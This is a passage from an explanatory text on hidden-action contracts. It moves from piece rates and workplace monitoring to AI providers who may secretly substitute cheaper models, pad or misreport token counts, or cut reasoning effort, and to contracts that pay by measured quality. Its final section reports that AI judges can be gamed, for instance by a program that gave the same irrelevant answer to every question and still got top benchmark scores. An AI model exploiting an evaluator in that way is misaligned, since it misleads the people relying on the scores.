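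The planters kept working when their pay was flat, but this isn't strong evidence of goodwill, because a supervisor watched them. A planter who did nothing all day would presumably have lost his job, so his income still depended on his results. All nine had also chosen to work for a company that paid piece rates, and other people might respond less to piece rates.

The employer's gain from piece rates could be much smaller than the change in effort. Piece rates cut the cost per tree by 13 percent in the experiment. But planters work less hard under a fixed wage, so they should accept lower pay, and Shearer estimates that after this adjustment a fixed wage would cost the firm only 2.7 percent more per tree than piece rates.

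Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, studied a pay change at a firm that workers could join or leave. In 1994 and 1995, Safelite Glass moved its windshield installers from hourly wages to piece rates of about 20 dollars per windshield, with a guaranteed minimum of about 11 dollars an hour. In records for 3,707 installers over 19 months, output per installer was 36 percent higher under piece rates, after allowing for the month and year. When Lazear compared the same installer's output under the two schemes, the gain was 20 percent. The other 16 points reflect differences in who was on piece rates, as Safelite kept more of its productive installers and could more easily hire others like them.

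Both figures are differences in logarithms that Lazear read as percentages. The exact conversions are 43 and 22 percent. Naked Capitalism's *Edward Lazear* (2021) similarly puts the gain in the published version at over 40 percent, with about half of it from effort.

Average paid sick hours at Safelite fell by almost 60 percent after the switch, but almost all of the fall came from turnover, and sick hours hardly changed for any given installer. In the laboratory study *Performance Pay and Multi-dimensional Sorting*, people who could choose between fixed and variable pay produced more under variable pay, largely because the more productive ones chose it. Variable pay also attracted people who were more willing to take risks.

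Safelite didn't assign the new scheme at random, and new managers had arrived shortly before it began, so its 20 percent figure is less reliable than Shearer's. The two figures are reassuringly close, but both jobs suit piece rates unusually well, because output is easy to count and poor work is easy to trace. Safelite's installers had to replace any windshield they broke, without extra pay, which discouraged them from trading quality for speed. In *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, a field experiment with more than 80 call-centre workers, pay based on relative performance raised productivity but also led workers to cheat and sabotage one another.

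### Less monitoring, same pay

An employer can also leave pay alone and change the chance of catching a cheat. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) studied experimental changes in monitoring at a company whose employees phoned people to ask for donations. There were 768 employees, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*. If all of them were "rational cheaters", Nagin and colleagues' term for people who shirk whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, less monitoring should have led to more cheating.

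A significant fraction did behave like this, but many employees didn't take advantage of the change. According to a summary by Innovation Growth Lab, those who took advantage tended to see their employer as unfair or uncaring. It isn't clear whether that view came before the decision to cheat, since someone who means to cheat may find it convenient to think badly of their employer.

A mix of rational cheaters and other workers makes contracts harder to design. Monitoring strict enough for the rational cheaters is unnecessary for everyone else, and the employer can't easily tell the two groups apart in advance.

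### Putting conscience into the cost vector

The employees who didn't respond to weaker monitoring don't disprove the model, because guilt might have outweighed anything they gained by cheating, however rarely the company checked. The cost vector can include guilt, pride and enjoyment as well as time and materials. If guilt adds 25 to the repairer's cost of a hasty repair, bringing it to 35, and a careful repair costs him 30, he repairs the machine carefully for any flat fee of at least 30.

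Some evidence fits this reply well. Gerhards (2013), in *Incentives for Motivated Agents*, ran an online experiment with employees of a humanitarian organisation. At any given piece rate, they chose more effort when the project matched the organisation's mission, as they would if effort cost them less.

The model cannot be tested if the costs can change with every contract, because for any contract and any action, some list of costs makes that action the agent's best choice. Researchers who infer the costs from the same choice they want to explain can therefore never be wrong. To test the model, they have to estimate the costs from some choices and use them to predict others, as Georgiadis and Powell did when they predicted performance under one pay scheme from trials of another.

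The assumption of a fixed cost vector can be tested, because it implies that a more generous flat wage won't change the agent's effort. In Fehr and colleagues' trust contracts, raising the wage by 10 tokens went with 0.4 more units of effort. The principal lost money on the raise, getting back only 4 tokens, but the increase in effort still contradicts any fixed cost vector. Gerhards also found signs that high pay weakened motivation, which again suggests that costs depend on the contract.

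Fairness theories deal with this by stating in advance how the agent's utility depends on the payments. In the version that Fehr and colleagues use, a player who earns x while his partner earns y has utility

x − a × max(y − x, 0) − b × max(x − y, 0).

The weight a measures how much the agent dislikes being behind, and b how much he dislikes being ahead. Suppose both are 1/2 for an agent in Hoppe and Schmitz's job. At a flat wage of 14, shirking would give him 14 and the principal nothing, which is worth 14 − 7 = 7 to him. Working is worth 8.33 to him on average, so he works. At a flat wage of 7, shirking leaves both players with 7, which is worth 7 to him. Working would leave him with 3 and the principal with much more, so he shirks. The same two weights therefore predict that he works at one wage and shirks at the other, and an experiment could show that they are wrong.

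Fehr, Klein and Schmidt (2007), in *Supplement to “Fairness and Contract Design”*, restrict the theory to two types of player, one selfish and one fair. This version accounts for the success of bonus contracts and the failure of trust contracts in their experiment, and for the better results of trust contracts in an earlier experiment with different payoffs. The researchers already knew those results, however, so this is a weaker test than a forecast would have been.

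In Hoppe and Schmitz's experiment, letting pairs exchange messages raised the share of high effort under flat pay from 6 to 40 percent. Messages don't change anyone's earnings, so a dislike of unequal earnings can't fully explain the results. These pairs also agreed on higher wages, and coders who read the messages found promises in about two thirds of the cases with high effort and almost none of the others. Hoppe and Schmitz's explanation is that agents feel guilty about breaking a promise.

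The model can include guilt in the cost vector as an extra cost of shirking after a promise. It then predicts that promises should matter less when the contract already makes work worthwhile. With revenue-based pay, coders found promises in 43 percent of the cases with high effort and 17 percent of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. The lack of a significant difference fits the guilt explanation, but only nine agents in that treatment shirked, too few to rule out a sizeable effect of promises.

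## What an AI provider can hide and how per-token pricing rewards it

A customer who buys text, code or analysis from an AI provider can see the result but not how the provider produces it. The work usually comes from a language model, a program that writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. Many recent models write out some reasoning before they answer, which takes more tokens and often improves the answer. Customers can often choose how much reasoning to buy, for example low, medium or high effort. Because the models need expensive hardware, most customers send their requests to a provider, which runs the model and usually charges a fixed price per token.

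The purchase fits the hidden-action model as follows:

- The customer is the principal, and the provider is the agent.
- The provider's action is its choice of a model and of how many tokens to spend on the request.
- The cost of the action is the cost of the computing.
- The outcome is whatever the customer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

The bill also lists a number of tokens, but the provider reports that number, so it is not independent evidence of what the provider did. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out another difference from the textbook model, in which the principal designs the contract. AI providers set their own prices and leave the customer little to negotiate.

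### How accuracy depends on the model and the tokens

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a provider that chooses both a model and a token budget. They assume that the accuracy of a model's answers rises quickly with the first tokens and then levels off:

q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx))

Here q is the percentage of questions the model gets right, M is the ceiling that q approaches, and k determines how fast it gets there. The model needs b tokens before it can finish any answer, so x counts only the tokens it spends on each question beyond b.

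Sreenivas and Larson fitted this curve to six small open models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered 2,962 questions from MATH, a set of competition math problems. For each token budget, they counted the questions the model had answered correctly within that budget. The curves fit closely, but they describe models that are cut off at the limit. A model told it had only 200 tokens might have answered more briefly.

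The two Llama 3.2 models, with about one billion and three billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), came out like this:

| | ceiling M | rate k | start-up tokens b | cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 50 | 0.00529 | 134 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3B | 82 | 0.00473 | 177 | 0.02 |

One unit of cost equals the value to the customer of one percentage point of accuracy. Sreenivas and Larson chose the costs rather than measuring them.

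### What fixed and per-token prices reward

Suppose the customer orders answers from the 3B model and can't tell which model she gets. The provider charges either 18 per answer or 0.03 per token, which come to the same amount for an answer of 600 tokens. The fitted curves give the accuracy in each case:

| what the provider runs | accuracy | computing cost | profit at 18 per answer | profit at 0.03 per token |
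|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, 600 tokens | 71% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 3B, 1,200 tokens | 81% | 24 | −6 | 12 |
| 1B, 200 tokens | 15% | 1 | 17 | 5 |
| 1B, 600 tokens | 46% | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| 1B, 1,200 tokens | 50% | 6 | 12 | 30 |

A fixed price or monthly subscription works like the repairer's flat fee, so the provider earns most by running the cheapest model for as few tokens as possible.

A per-token price removes the provider's incentive to stop early but gives it an incentive to generate too many tokens. The provider also still prefers the cheaper model, because it makes 0.025 on each token from the 1B model and only 0.01 on each token from the 3B model. It therefore wants to run the 1B model for as long as it can, and the customer then pays 36 for answers that are right half the time.

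Even a provider that runs the promised model profits from longer answers. Going from 600 to 1,200 tokens on the 3B model adds about 10 points of accuracy, worth about 10 to the customer, but she pays 18 more. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tests this kind of padding on real outputs and finds that providers can lengthen answers substantially while leaving them about as useful as before, and that customers can check for this padding using only the responses.

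### Paying a share of the value

Sreenivas and Larson replace the price with a linear contract, in which the provider gets a share α of the value of the accuracy. Its payoff is αq(x) − cx, where c is the cost per token. Leaving the start-up tokens aside for the moment, the provider's choice of budget follows in three steps:

1. One more token raises accuracy by Mke^(−kx), so it earns the provider αMke^(−kx) and costs it c.
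2. The provider keeps going until the two are equal, which happens at x = (1/k) ln(αMk/c).
3. This number is positive only if α is greater than c/(Mk). Below that share, even the first token costs more than it earns.

Sreenivas and Larson call c/(Mk) the activation threshold, τ. It is 0.005/(50 × 0.00529), or about 0.019, for the 1B model and about 0.052 for the 3B model. The start-up tokens don't change the best budget for a provider that takes the job, but the provider has to earn back their cost. With that cost included, the provider breaks even only at a share of about 0.05 with the 1B model and about 0.15 with the 3B model.

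Like the web designer, the provider switches to the costlier option, here the better model, once its share is high enough. Working through the Llama fits gives these results:

| share | model | tokens | accuracy | provider keeps | customer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1B | 512 | 43% | 3.5 | 37.2 |
| 0.36 | 1B | 691 | 47% | 13.6 | 30.3 |
| 0.37 | 3B | 594 | 71% | 14.2 | 44.5 |
| 0.50 | 3B | 657 | 74% | 23.6 | 36.8 |
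| 1 | 3B | 804 | 78% | 61.7 | 0 |

Between 0.36 and 0.37, accuracy rises by 23 points while the token count falls by about 100. A customer who measured effort by token count would think the provider had reduced its effort.

Start-up tokens delay the switch considerably because the 3B model needs more of them and each one costs four times as much. Without them, the provider would switch at about 0.22. But if the better model has a lower activation threshold than the cheaper one and start-up tokens are negligible, the provider prefers the better model at every share that makes any work worthwhile.

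If the provider had only one model, the customer would keep (1 − α)M(1 − τ/α), which is largest at α = √τ. That gives a share of 0.14 for the 1B model and 0.23 for the 3B model. But at 0.23 the provider would still run the 1B model, so the customer has to raise the share to the switching point, roughly 0.37, to get the 3B model. She should pay the higher share, because it leaves her 44.5, compared with 37.2 at 0.14. The total surplus is then 58.7, close to the 61.7 that the provider could produce if it kept everything. The hidden choice therefore wastes little surplus, and the customer loses much more in rent to the provider.

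Sreenivas and Larson confirm that adding a fixed fee to the share changes neither the model nor the budget. They also confirm that selling the whole project to the provider would solve the problem here, if limited liability allowed it.

### How well a learning program finds the switch

Sreenivas and Larson then had a learning algorithm act as the provider, without access to the fitted curves. In each of 2,000 rounds, it received a random share, picked a model and one of 21 token budgets, and observed its payoff on 16 questions. For the Llama pair on MATH, the theory predicts a switch at a share of 0.367, and the algorithm learned to switch at 0.409. They repeated the experiment on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects.

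| cheaper and better model | MATH, predicted | MATH, learned | MMLU-Pro, predicted | MMLU-Pro, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, Llama 3B | 0.367 | 0.409 | 0.589 | 0.633 |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B, 7B | 0.731 | 0.817 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, E4B | 0.255 | 0.286 | 0.339 | 0.286 |
| Llama 1B, Gemma 4 E4B | 0.419 | 0.388 | 0.520 | 0.592 |

In four other cases, the theory predicted that the provider would use the same model at every share, and the algorithm did. A second algorithm, playing the customer against the trained provider, settled on a share close to the one the theory predicted would be best.

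The agreement between the experiment and the theory is weaker evidence than it seems, because Sreenivas and Larson picked most of the costs so that a switch would occur and built the theory's own formula into the way the algorithm estimates its payoffs. A version without the formula showed similar trends but took longer to learn. The experiment shows that a profit-maximising program will end up roughly at the result derived by calculus, but it doesn't show how real companies choose models.

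They also had three larger language models play the provider, giving each a description of the job and a record of the last 20 rounds. All three moved to the better Llama model as the share rose. But two of them chose it too often at low shares, and all three bought fewer tokens than would have paid off.

The contract also works only if the customer can measure accuracy exactly and for free. She can do this for maths problems with known answers, but she wouldn't pay for answers she already had.

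### Reporting more tokens than the model produced

A provider that charges by the token can also raise its revenue without changing the output. Artola Velasco and colleagues observe that the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", and the provider could report four: "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer gets the same word and pays twice as much. She sees only the text and the bill, so she can't tell which split the model used.

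This also makes advertised prices hard to compare. A provider that charges half as much per token as its rival but reports twice as many tokens earns the same on each answer, and may win customers by looking cheaper.

Artola Velasco and colleagues show that a provider has no incentive to misreport how a text was split into tokens only if the price of the text is the sum of the prices of its characters. They assume that the price of a text is the sum of the prices of its tokens and that every single character is also a token. If two ways of splitting the same text had different prices, the provider would gain by reporting the more expensive one. So every split must have the same price, including the split into single characters. If all characters have the same price, the customer pays per character.

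If the provider charges per character, its costs still depend on tokens, so its margin varies. Suppose it used to charge 4 per token, each token costs it 2, and a token averages four characters. It can keep the same average margin by charging 1 per character. A text of 1,000 characters that takes 250 tokens then brings in 1,000 and costs the provider 500, so the margin is 50 percent, as before. If a text of the same length in another language takes 400 tokens, it costs the provider 800 and the margin falls to 20 percent. The provider therefore earns less on customers whose texts take more tokens per character, and might prefer not to serve them.

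Paying per character solves only a narrow problem, because the provider still gains from longer answers and cheaper models, and the customer can't count the characters of reasoning she never sees.

An auditor could check the token counts instead. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez describe a test that compares the reported number of tokens with the number the model would typically use for the same text. It caught simulated dishonest providers after fewer than about 70 answers, with at most a 5 percent chance of ever accusing an honest one. However, the auditor needs the model's probabilities for each token, and the provider of a private model would have to agree to share them or be forced to. Both papers simulate dishonest providers on open models, so they show that the incentive exists and how large it could be, but not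 whether any company has acted on it.

### Why a substituted model is hard to spot

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examine whether a customer can tell when a provider has replaced the model she ordered with a cheaper one. They find substitution hard to detect because she can usually only send requests and read the replies, which are often the same from a good model and a slightly worse one.

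The two models have similar rows in the distribution matrix. If the 3B model gets 71 percent of some questions right and its replacement gets 46 percent, a customer who knows the first figure needs about 40 questions to tell them apart, allowing a 5 percent chance of error each way. If the replacement gets 69 percent, she needs about 5,700. The substitutions that are hardest to detect also harm her least per answer, although a provider with millions of customers can still save a lot of money from them.

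A customer who can run a genuine copy of the model on her own machine can compare its replies with the provider's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that does this and detects substitution more reliably than earlier tests for the same number of requests. But it works only for models she can get a copy of, and a customer who can run the model herself needs the provider less. Cai and colleagues also consider secure hardware that could certify which model ran, which would let the customer write the choice of model into the contract.

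### Evidence of what providers have done

A provider with an incentive to cheat may not do so. In the call-centre experiment, many employees behaved as before when monitoring weakened, and a large provider also has a reputation to protect. The strongest evidence of substitution concerns unofficial resellers, which have less reputation to lose.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated services that resell access to well-known models, often to customers in countries where the official provider doesn't sell. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of them. Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models on each of three popular services, using a tool that identifies a model from its answers to set questions. Of the 24 combinations of service and model, 11 failed.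 On a test with known models, the tool wrongly flagged honest services only 3 percent of the time, so false alarms can't explain 11 failures.

The tool's evidence is less convincing on which model the customer got instead. For two resellers' "GPT-5" services, the closest match it found was GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Yet those services scored within 8 percentage points of the real GPT-5 on hard competition maths, which a model that small could hardly do. The tool picks the closest match from a list, and the true model may not have been on it.

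Another result suggests that resellers hide cuts in effort. All three resellers of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 percent through them and 84 percent through Google directly. The researchers suspect that the resellers ran the right model with its reasoning turned off or reduced, which would save money without changing its style of answering. They can't confirm this, and they say that none of their evidence establishes intent. Prices showed no relation to the loss in accuracy, but 24 cases are too few to rule one out.

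Zhang, Zhang and Liu tested effort directly in an audit, *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (November 2026). They note that a reseller charging a flat fee gains by reducing the reasoning a customer ordered, while one that adds a markup to each token gains by increasing it.

Their method needs no access to the official provider. The auditor sends each problem twice in random order, once at the effort level she paid for and once at a lower one. If the reseller treats both requests alike, each answer is equally likely to be the better one, and the chance that the higher-effort answer wins seven times in a row is 1 in 128. If the higher-effort answer keeps winning, the auditor certifies the service. The stopping rule limits the chance of certifying a cheating reseller to 5 percent.

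Seven resellers together passed 69 of 89 audits. Of the 20 failed audits, 9 looked like downgrades, with poor answers at both levels of effort, and 11 looked like upgrades, with good answers at both. One reseller passed all 20 of its audits, and each of the other six failed at least one. The auditors paid about five times as much per request at a reseller that ran low-effort requests at a higher effort as at one that followed the instruction.

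Some of these failures could be innocent, because the gap between high and low effort also changes at the source. For Gemini 3 Flash, it ranged from 7 to 26 percentage points over four dates, and an honest reseller might fail when the gap is small. The extreme cases are harder to excuse. In four of the downgrades, both scores were close to zero and the answers arrived within two or three seconds. In one of the upgrades, accuracy with reasoning switched off was 97 percent, compared with 46 percent on an honest channel.

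The audit could not cover 7 of the 27 models the researchers tried, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. A single audit of Fable 5.2 would have cost more than 10 dollars. The other six models did about equally well at high and low effort on every type of problem whose answers a program could check. On such problems, a customer who orders high effort and gets low effort loses little accuracy. But if she pays by the token, she loses money on reasoning that makes no difference, even when the provider is honest.

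### When an official provider's quality drops

In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, Anthropic blamed three infrastructure bugs for weeks of worse answers from its Claude models and said that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. One of the bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, The Decoder reported. Anthropic's own checks missed the problems at first, and early complaints were hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. If the company that runs the model needs weeks to notice a fault, a customer with a few hundred answers has little chance of noticing a deliberate change of the same size.

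The second episode did involve effort. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium because, it said, some users waited so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. This was one of three changes behind six weeks of complaints, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The changes affected different users at different times, so the symptoms varied widely. Anthropic had fixed all three by April 20 and reset its subscribers' usage limits. Customers who bought direct access to the models were not affected.

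Lower effort makes answers faster and reduces the cost of serving customers on a fixed subscription. The change therefore fits both Anthropic's explanation and the incentive that the model predicts, and we can't tell from it which one mattered. It was not fully hidden, because Claude Code users could set the effort back to high. But Fortune (2026) reported that Pro subscribers could not do so in the desktop app or in Cowork, another Anthropic product. There, they paid a fixed price for an amount of effort that only Anthropic controlled.

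Prices that depend on results would give providers a reason to keep effort up, whatever their motives. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that a large customer, such as a healthcare company, could negotiate such prices, or a provider could offer them to win business from its rivals. But someone has to judge the quality of each answer, and the judgment will sometimes be wrong. A provider that pays for an expensive model and then gets a low score by bad luck may decide that a cheaper one would have been good enough.

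## Paying AI providers by measured quality

A customer who can't see which model her provider runs can still pay according to how good the answers are. In the simplest case, an automatic test passes or fails each answer, and she pays t for a pass and nothing for a failure. Suppose the strong model she ordered costs the provider 0.06 per answer and passes 90 percent of the time, while a weak one costs 0.01 and passes 60 percent. The provider runs the strong model if 0.9t − 0.06 ≥ 0.6t − 0.01. The payment for a pass must therefore be at least the difference in cost divided by the difference in pass rates, 0.05/0.3, or about 0.17.

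If the weak model passes 80 percent of the time instead, the payment rises to 0.05/0.1 = 0.50:

| weak model passes | payment for a pass | average payment | provider's profit | strong model worth ordering if a pass is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.47 or more |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 4.40 or more |

The last column compares the strong model with paying a flat 0.01 for the weak one. If the customer could see which model ran, a pass would have to be worth only 0.17 in the first case and 0.50 in the second for the strong model to be the better choice. As cheap models get closer in quality to the best one, she has to pay more to ensure that she gets the best one, even though she benefits less from it.

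### When the customer doesn't know the costs

The customer can estimate pass rates from past data, but the provider's costs are private. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, study a customer who knows the distribution matrix F but not the cost vector:

- An automatic evaluator scores each answer from 1 to m. The scores are the outcomes, and the scores that a model gets on typical requests form its row of F.
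- The customer wants the best model, action n, which is also the costliest.
- She knows only an upper bound b on how much more the best model costs than the cheapest one.

A contract is cost-robust if it makes the provider run the best model whatever the costs are, as long as they respect the bound.

The solution comes from statistics. Suppose the customer had to judge from a single score whether the best model wrote an answer, using a test that accepts some scores and rejects others. A false positive is an accepted answer from a weaker model, and a false negative is a rejected answer from the best one. Let FP be the false positive rate for the weaker model the test accepts most often, FN the false negative rate, and TP = 1 − FN the rate at which the test accepts the best model's answers.

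Saig and colleagues use two measures of how bad a test is, the sum R = FP + FN and the ratio ρ = FP/TP. If R* and ρ* are the lowest values that any test can reach, then among all cost-robust contracts

- the smallest possible budget, meaning the most the customer might have to pay for one answer, is b/(1 − R*)
- the smallest possible expected payment is b/(1 − ρ*).

The proof treats a contract as a test multiplied by a sum of money:

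1. Suppose the contract pays B for the scores that a test accepts and nothing for the rest. Any other contract also has this form if the test can accept some scores only part of the time.
2. The provider is most tempted when every weaker model costs b less than the best one. A contract that works in that case works for all costs within the bound.
3. The best model then earns B × TP on average, and the most tempting weaker model earns B × FP. The difference must be at least b, so B must be at least b/(TP − FP). Since TP − FP = 1 − R, this is the first formula.
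4. Multiplying B by TP gives the expected payment, b × TP/(TP − FP) = b/(1 − ρ).

With only one weaker model, 1/ρ is the likelihood ratio of the accepted scores, so the second formula is the likelihood-ratio payment from the linear programs.

The two objectives can lead to different contracts. Suppose the test in the first example also separates good passes from excellent ones:

| | poor | good | excellent |
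|---|---|---|---|
| weak model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| strong model | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With b = 0.05, the customer can choose between two tests:

| scores that earn the payment | FP | FN | R | ρ | payment | average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good and excellent | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| excellent only | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Paying for both grades requires a smaller budget than paying only for excellent answers. Paying only for excellent answers costs less on average, but it leaves the provider unpaid for 60 percent of its honest work, and a risk-averse provider would not accept that on these terms.

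For two models, 1 − R* is the total variation distance between their rows. This is the sum of the differences in probability over the scores that the strong model gets more often, here 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The smallest budget is b divided by this distance. If there are several weaker models, the distance is measured from the best model's row to the closest mixture of the other rows. As in Hermalin and Katz's test, no budget is large enough if some mixture matches the best model's row exactly.

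When F satisfies MLRP, the contract with the smallest budget is a threshold contract, and the one with the smallest expected payment pays only for the top score. Saig and colleagues point out that some services already offer something close to a threshold contract by letting dissatisfied customers regenerate an answer for free.

Payments are proportional to the cost bound b, so a customer who sets b twice as high as necessary pays twice as much. If the best model costs between a and b more than each of the others, the cost-robust budget is at most b/a times the budget she would need if she knew the costs.

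### The first benchmark results

Saig and colleagues tested their contracts on the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and CodeLlama, which are now long out of date. From electricity use, they estimated that running these models cost about $0.18, $0.24 and $0.64 per million tokens, respectively.

The CodeLlama experiments used two sets of programming problems with pass-or-fail tests, HumanEval and MBPP. On both, a customer who knew only the range of costs had to pay about 15 percent more for a pass than one who knew each cost. Payments were higher for MBPP, although its problems are easier, because the three models' pass rates were closer together on MBPP.

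MT-Bench has 80 conversational questions, and GPT-4 graded the Llama 2 models' answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the lowest possible expected payment and the lowest possible budget, in dollars per million tokens, for contracts that never pay less for a higher score.

| | costs known | only the range known | increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| expected payment | 4.19 | 4.82 | 15% |
| budget | 6.16 | 6.63 | 7.6% |

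The paper puts the second increase at 1.7 percent, which doesn't match its own figures. Saig and colleagues call these increases marginal, but the 15 percent mostly reflects the assumed costs. The 70B model cost $0.46 more than the smallest model and $0.40 more than the middle one, and the first difference is about 15 percent larger. If the weaker models' costs had been further apart, the increase could have been much larger.

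Not being able to see which model the provider uses costs the customer far more. Even if she knows every cost, she pays $4.19 on average for computing that costs $0.64, because GPT-4 gave the 70B model nearly the same grades as the others.

If the contract may pay less for higher scores, the cost-robust expected payment drops to $0.92, but the largest payment is $73.40. These figures imply that nearly all the pay comes from a score that the 70B model receives about one time in 80. On an 80-question benchmark, only one or two answers could receive that score, so this contract is no more practical than the design award.

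### A cheap check before a costly one

Better evidence lowers what a customer must pay the provider, but a good judge also costs money. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* studies a customer who sees the result of a free check and then decides whether to pay for a second one. Her contract states which results of the free check lead to the second, what she pays the provider if there is no second check, and what she pays after each possible result of the second check.

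One of the paper's examples has a strong model that costs 1 to run and two weak models that cost nothing. The second check costs the customer 1, and its result is independent of the first check's.

| | passes free check | passes paid check | passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| weak model A | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| weak model B | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| strong model | 60% | 60% | 36% |

The strong model passes the free check as often as B and the paid check as often as A. The customer's best option is to run the paid check only on answers that pass the free one, and to pay 16.67 for each answer that passes both. The provider then earns an average of 6 by using the strong model, or 5 after costs, the same as it would keep by using A. The customer also spends an average of 0.6 on paid checks, for a total of 6.6, compared with 7 if it ran the paid check on every answer.

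The cost of inspection can also cancel the whole gain from the work. Suppose good work is worth 2 to the customer and costs the provider 1, and only an inspection that costs 1 can show whether the provider did it. The two costs add up to the work's value, so the customer gains nothing by ordering it. In the standard model, which has no inspection costs, a linear contract always leaves the principal (here, the customer) with some gain when there is a surplus.

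Once the customer has decided which first results to inspect, a linear program gives the payments. But a first check with 10 possible results allows 1,024 inspection plans, and one with 50 allows about a quadrillion. The paper gives fast methods for two cases. In the first, the number of models or the number of possible results is small. In the second, the two checks are independent, both satisfy MLRP and the customer wants the costliest model. In that case, the best contract needs to pay for at most one result of each check.

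In general, finding the best contract is NP-hard, and no fast method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of its value to the customer unless P = NP. In the proof, each weak model can be caught only if the first result is one of two among the many possible. The customer therefore has to find the smallest set of first results to inspect that catches every weak model, which is a classic hard problem. This difficulty matters little when the provider has six models and the test is short, because a computer can try every plan.

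### Rare inspections and huge payments

An inspection can raise the payment here, which Ezra and colleagues ruled out. In the example above, the customer could therefore inspect only one in a thousand of the answers that pass the free check and pay 16,667 when one passes the inspection. As with Mirrlees's severe penalties, no contract is the best one, because she could always inspect even less often. The paper considers two restrictions, either of which restores an optimum:

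| | share of passing answers she inspects | total cost to customer |
|---|---|---|
| she inspects all of them | 100% | 6.6 |
| an inspection can't raise the payment | 62.5% | 6.375 |
| she can't commit to inspecting | 52.5% | 6.315 |
| neither restriction | close to 0 | close to 6 |

Under the first restriction, she pays 13.33 for passing the free check and withholds it if an inspection goes badly.

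If she can't commit to inspecting, the provider has to believe that she will, so inspecting must cost her no more than skipping it. She can do this by paying about 10.5 for an answer she doesn't inspect and 15.9 for one that passes inspection. An inspection then costs her 1 plus an average payment of 9.5, the same as not inspecting, so the provider has no reason to doubt that she will inspect about half the time. These payments remove the temptation, which arose in Ezra and colleagues' model, to skip inspections.

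### Adaptive contracts on real benchmarks

The paper's first study uses AlpacaEval, a set of 805 questions on which a judge compares each model's answer with a reference answer from GPT-4 Turbo. The provider can run GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o, all since superseded. The free check tests whether the answer has at least 250 characters. The comparison with the reference costs $0.30, roughly the price of a human judge. An answer that beats the reference is worth $2 to the customer.

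| | long answers | short answers that win | long answers that win | computing cost | value to customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79% | 22% | 5% | $0.0003 | $0.17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 39% | 44% | $0.0003 | $0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 46% | 55% | $0.0047 | $1.08 |

Under the best contract, the customer pays $0.03 for a long answer without checking it further. She sends short answers to the judge and pays $0.47 for each one that wins. The provider then runs GPT-4o, and the customer keeps $1.00 per answer, 14 percent more than under the best non-adaptive contract. Under that contract, which depends only on length, the provider runs GPT-4o mini, as it would anyway because that model is the cheapest of the three. If the customer could see which model the provider ran, she would keep about $1.075, so the adaptive contract gives her about three fifths of the possible gain from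 switching to GPT-4o.

The 14 percent figure is uncertain. When the researchers drew 100 new samples of questions from the same data, the adaptive contract did better in about 90 of them, by about 1.5 to 21 percent.

The second study uses SWE-bench, in which models fix reported bugs in real software and tests check the fixes. GPT-5 solved 65 percent of the problems, and GPT-5 mini solved 60 percent at an eighth of the cost. If payment depended on whether a single bug was fixed, the customer would have to pay an average of about 11 times GPT-5's cost to give the provider a reason to use it instead of GPT-5 mini. If she sampled ten bugs from a large job and paid only when all ten were fixed, the average payment would fall to about 1.5 times GPT-5's cost, but the provider would be paid for about one job in 75.

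In the adaptive version, the customer tests two fixes and then decides whether to test eight more. When tests are cheap, she should continue only if both fixes pass. When tests cost more, she should continue only if both fail, because she then runs the extra tests less often. With GPT-5, both fixes fail only 12 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for both passing. When tests are very expensive, she should stop after two. Extra tests are useful only if some result leads to a payment, so the policy of continuing after two failures rewards work that fails at first and then does well. The customer would have to hide which fixes she tests first, because otherwise the provider could spoil them on purpose.

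### A judge the provider can't game

All these contracts assume that a higher score means a better answer, which is doubtful when the judge is an AI. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT-Bench, an early benchmark graded by GPT-4, reports that AI judges can favour longer answers, the answer they see first and their own writing. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) also lists a preference for answers that look authoritative or are well formatted. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), a program that gave the same irrelevant answer to every question got top scores from the automatic judges of both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval.

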